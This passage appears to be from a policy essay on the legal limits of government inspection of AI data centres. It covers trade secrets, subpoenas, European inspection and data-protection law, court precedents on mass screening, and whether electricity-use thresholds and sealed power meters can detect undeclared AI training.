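The challenge procedure could fail even if the accusation were true. The accusing state may not want to reveal its source, and an American judge can't issue a criminal warrant on a bare accusation. The Act also lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security and forbids sending samples to laboratories abroad. Those limits helped win support for the treaty in the Senate, but other countries could copy them. If an AI treaty had the same exemptions, American inspectors couldn't be sure of entering a suspicious data centre in China.

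### Trade secrets and compelled disclosure

Dow argued that trade-secret law should have protected its plant from government photography. The Court replied that the agency wanted the pictures to regulate Dow, not to compete with it. Federal law makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without authorisation, and an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act helps agencies withhold them from the public. These rules limit what the government can do with trade secrets but generally don't prevent it from collecting them.

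The government may sometimes have to compensate a company if it discloses the company's trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), which concerned pesticide test data, the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property under the Fifth Amendment. A company could have a claim if the law promised confidentiality when it submitted the data and the government later broke that promise, but not if it submitted the data knowing that the agency might disclose it. An AI reporting law therefore needs to state in advance who will see chip counts, training plans and customers' names.

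Companies have only limited grounds for refusing to produce records. A subpoena must be specific, relevant to a lawful inquiry and not unreasonably burdensome, but the agency issuing it doesn't need probable cause. Corporations have no right against self-incrimination. BIS can subpoena records to check a suspicious sale, but a company could much more easily challenge a demand for every record in a data centre.

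An AI company's most valuable secret is often its finished model, which an inspector could carry away on a few disks. Inspectors can reduce that risk by reading chips' serial numbers and running agreed tests on the operator's own machines, without copying the model. The chemical weapons law lets companies claim compensation from the United States if an international inspector wrongly discloses their secrets. Offering AI companies similar compensation could be extremely expensive, since one leaked model might have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

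### How European law differs

European courts also protect business premises, but they often focus on whether an intrusion was proportionate. In *Société Colas Est v. France* (2002), the European Court of Human Rights found that French competition officials violated companies' right to respect for their premises by raiding them without a judge's approval or adequate safeguards. The court accepted that governments may have wider powers over business premises than over homes.

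The European Commission can order competition inspections by its own decision, and a company that refuses to cooperate risks a fine. If officials need force to enter, a national judge may check that the measures are not arbitrary or excessive but can't reconsider whether the inspection is necessary. The Commission's powers over general-purpose AI models include no comparable right to search buildings, so national authorities would largely have to find undeclared sites using other laws.

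European judges also restrict what inspectors may look for. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice annulled two inspections of the German railway company Deutsche Bahn that had been prompted by documents found on an earlier visit. Before that visit, European Commission officials had told the inspectors about a separate suspicion, and the documents related to it. An official who entered a data centre to check its energy use could face a similar challenge if the real aim were to investigate the AI training done there.

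EU data protection law covers information about living people, such as staff lists, phone locations and a sole trader's meter readings. It does not normally cover a large company's total electricity use. An organisation may collect personal data only for a specified purpose, must keep no more than it needs, and must have a legal basis for any new use. A separate directive applies to the police.

The most useful European precedent on mass screening is a 2022 Court of Justice ruling on airline passenger data. The law at issue requires airlines to send passenger records to national authorities, whose computers search them for signs of terrorism and serious crime. At least five out of six people the computers flagged in 2018 and 2019 were false matches. The court upheld the law but interpreted it strictly. A person must review each match, the authorities must set their criteria in advance, and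 they can't use self-learning AI to change those criteria.

### Screening lawful users to find a rare violation

Supporters of bulk screening can point out that it requires little from most companies. Searching for large electricity loads doesn't involve entering buildings or reading messages, and the harm from a dangerous covert project might be enormous. Opponents answer that an agency with a large database will find other uses for it, and that nearly everyone it screens is innocent. With so few violators, even a very accurate test would mostly flag lawful sites.

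American courts have allowed some searches that rarely find an offender. In 1990 the Supreme Court upheld a drink-driving checkpoint in Michigan that had stopped 126 vehicles and led to two arrests, or 1.6 per cent. Ten years later it struck down drug checkpoints in Indianapolis that had stopped 1,161 vehicles and led to 104 arrests, or 9 per cent. The Court allowed the Michigan checkpoint despite its lower arrest rate because it dealt with an immediate danger on the road, while the Indianapolis checkpoints mainly served ordinary crime control.

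A screening programme for AI would therefore be more likely to survive a legal challenge if its main purpose were to enforce a safety rule and prosecution were secondary. It would also need an actual rule to enforce, because otherwise the agency would be searching companies' records for evidence of legal activity. The potential severity of AI risks may justify a reporting law, but it does not make a suspicious electricity bill stronger evidence against a company.

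Chatrie may strengthen the opponents' case. In *The Supreme Court just ruled that police need a warrant*, Jacobs quotes Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, who thinks the ruling "plants the seeds" for warrant requirements on other forms of mass surveillance. Geofence warrants also show how quickly an investigative tool can spread. Google received its first request in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020. But a factory's monthly electricity total reveals very little about anyone's private life, unlike location data, which tracks people into homes and clinics.

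Limiting screening to sites above 1 MW would exclude every ordinary house and most small businesses. A 1 per cent false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 14 of the roughly 1,400 data centres above that size that the EIA expects to survey. With a 0.1 MW threshold, the same rate would wrongly flag tens of thousands of the millions of American businesses with similar loads. But the 1 MW threshold would miss a 10^24 FLOP run, which needs about 0.4 MW, so stricter AI limits would require more intrusive screening.

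Agencies could also ask for less detailed data. A utility can report that a site used 3,600 MWh in a 30-day month, an average of 5 MW, without supplying its 15-minute readings. From that total, an agency can calculate that the site could have run at most about 3,800 H100s continuously, but it can't tell when people or machines were working. An investigator who still had good reason to suspect the site could ask a judge for the detailed readings.

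An agency's promise is not enough to limit the reuse of customer data. In Sacramento, a pre-printed sentence on a form allowed routine searches under an exception meant for real investigations. A stronger rule would require the utility to withhold customers' names until a judge approved their release, record every request and delete data on sites that investigators had cleared. Banning the use of the data for unrelated offences would further protect lawful businesses, though legislators might hesitate to make investigators ignore evidence of a serious crime.

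The least intrusive test would reveal only whether an operator had broken a rule. In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), the Supreme Court held that using a drug-sniffing dog around a lawfully stopped car was not a search, because a trained dog reveals only drugs that nobody has a right to possess. A location check on a chip comes fairly close to such a test if it reports only whether the chip is inside a permitted area. But a slow connection can cause an honest owner to fail the check, so officials should respond to a failure by questioning the owner rather than raiding the site.

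No equally narrow test exists for training. An inspector could seal a power meter and have it display only "compliant" or "not compliant", but the result would be no more accurate than the power reading, which Kimpson and colleagues found to be an imprecise guide to computation. Until inspectors have a more accurate method, they will have to choose between seeing more of a company's work and accepting that the company could do a large amount of undeclared training and still get a compliant reading.
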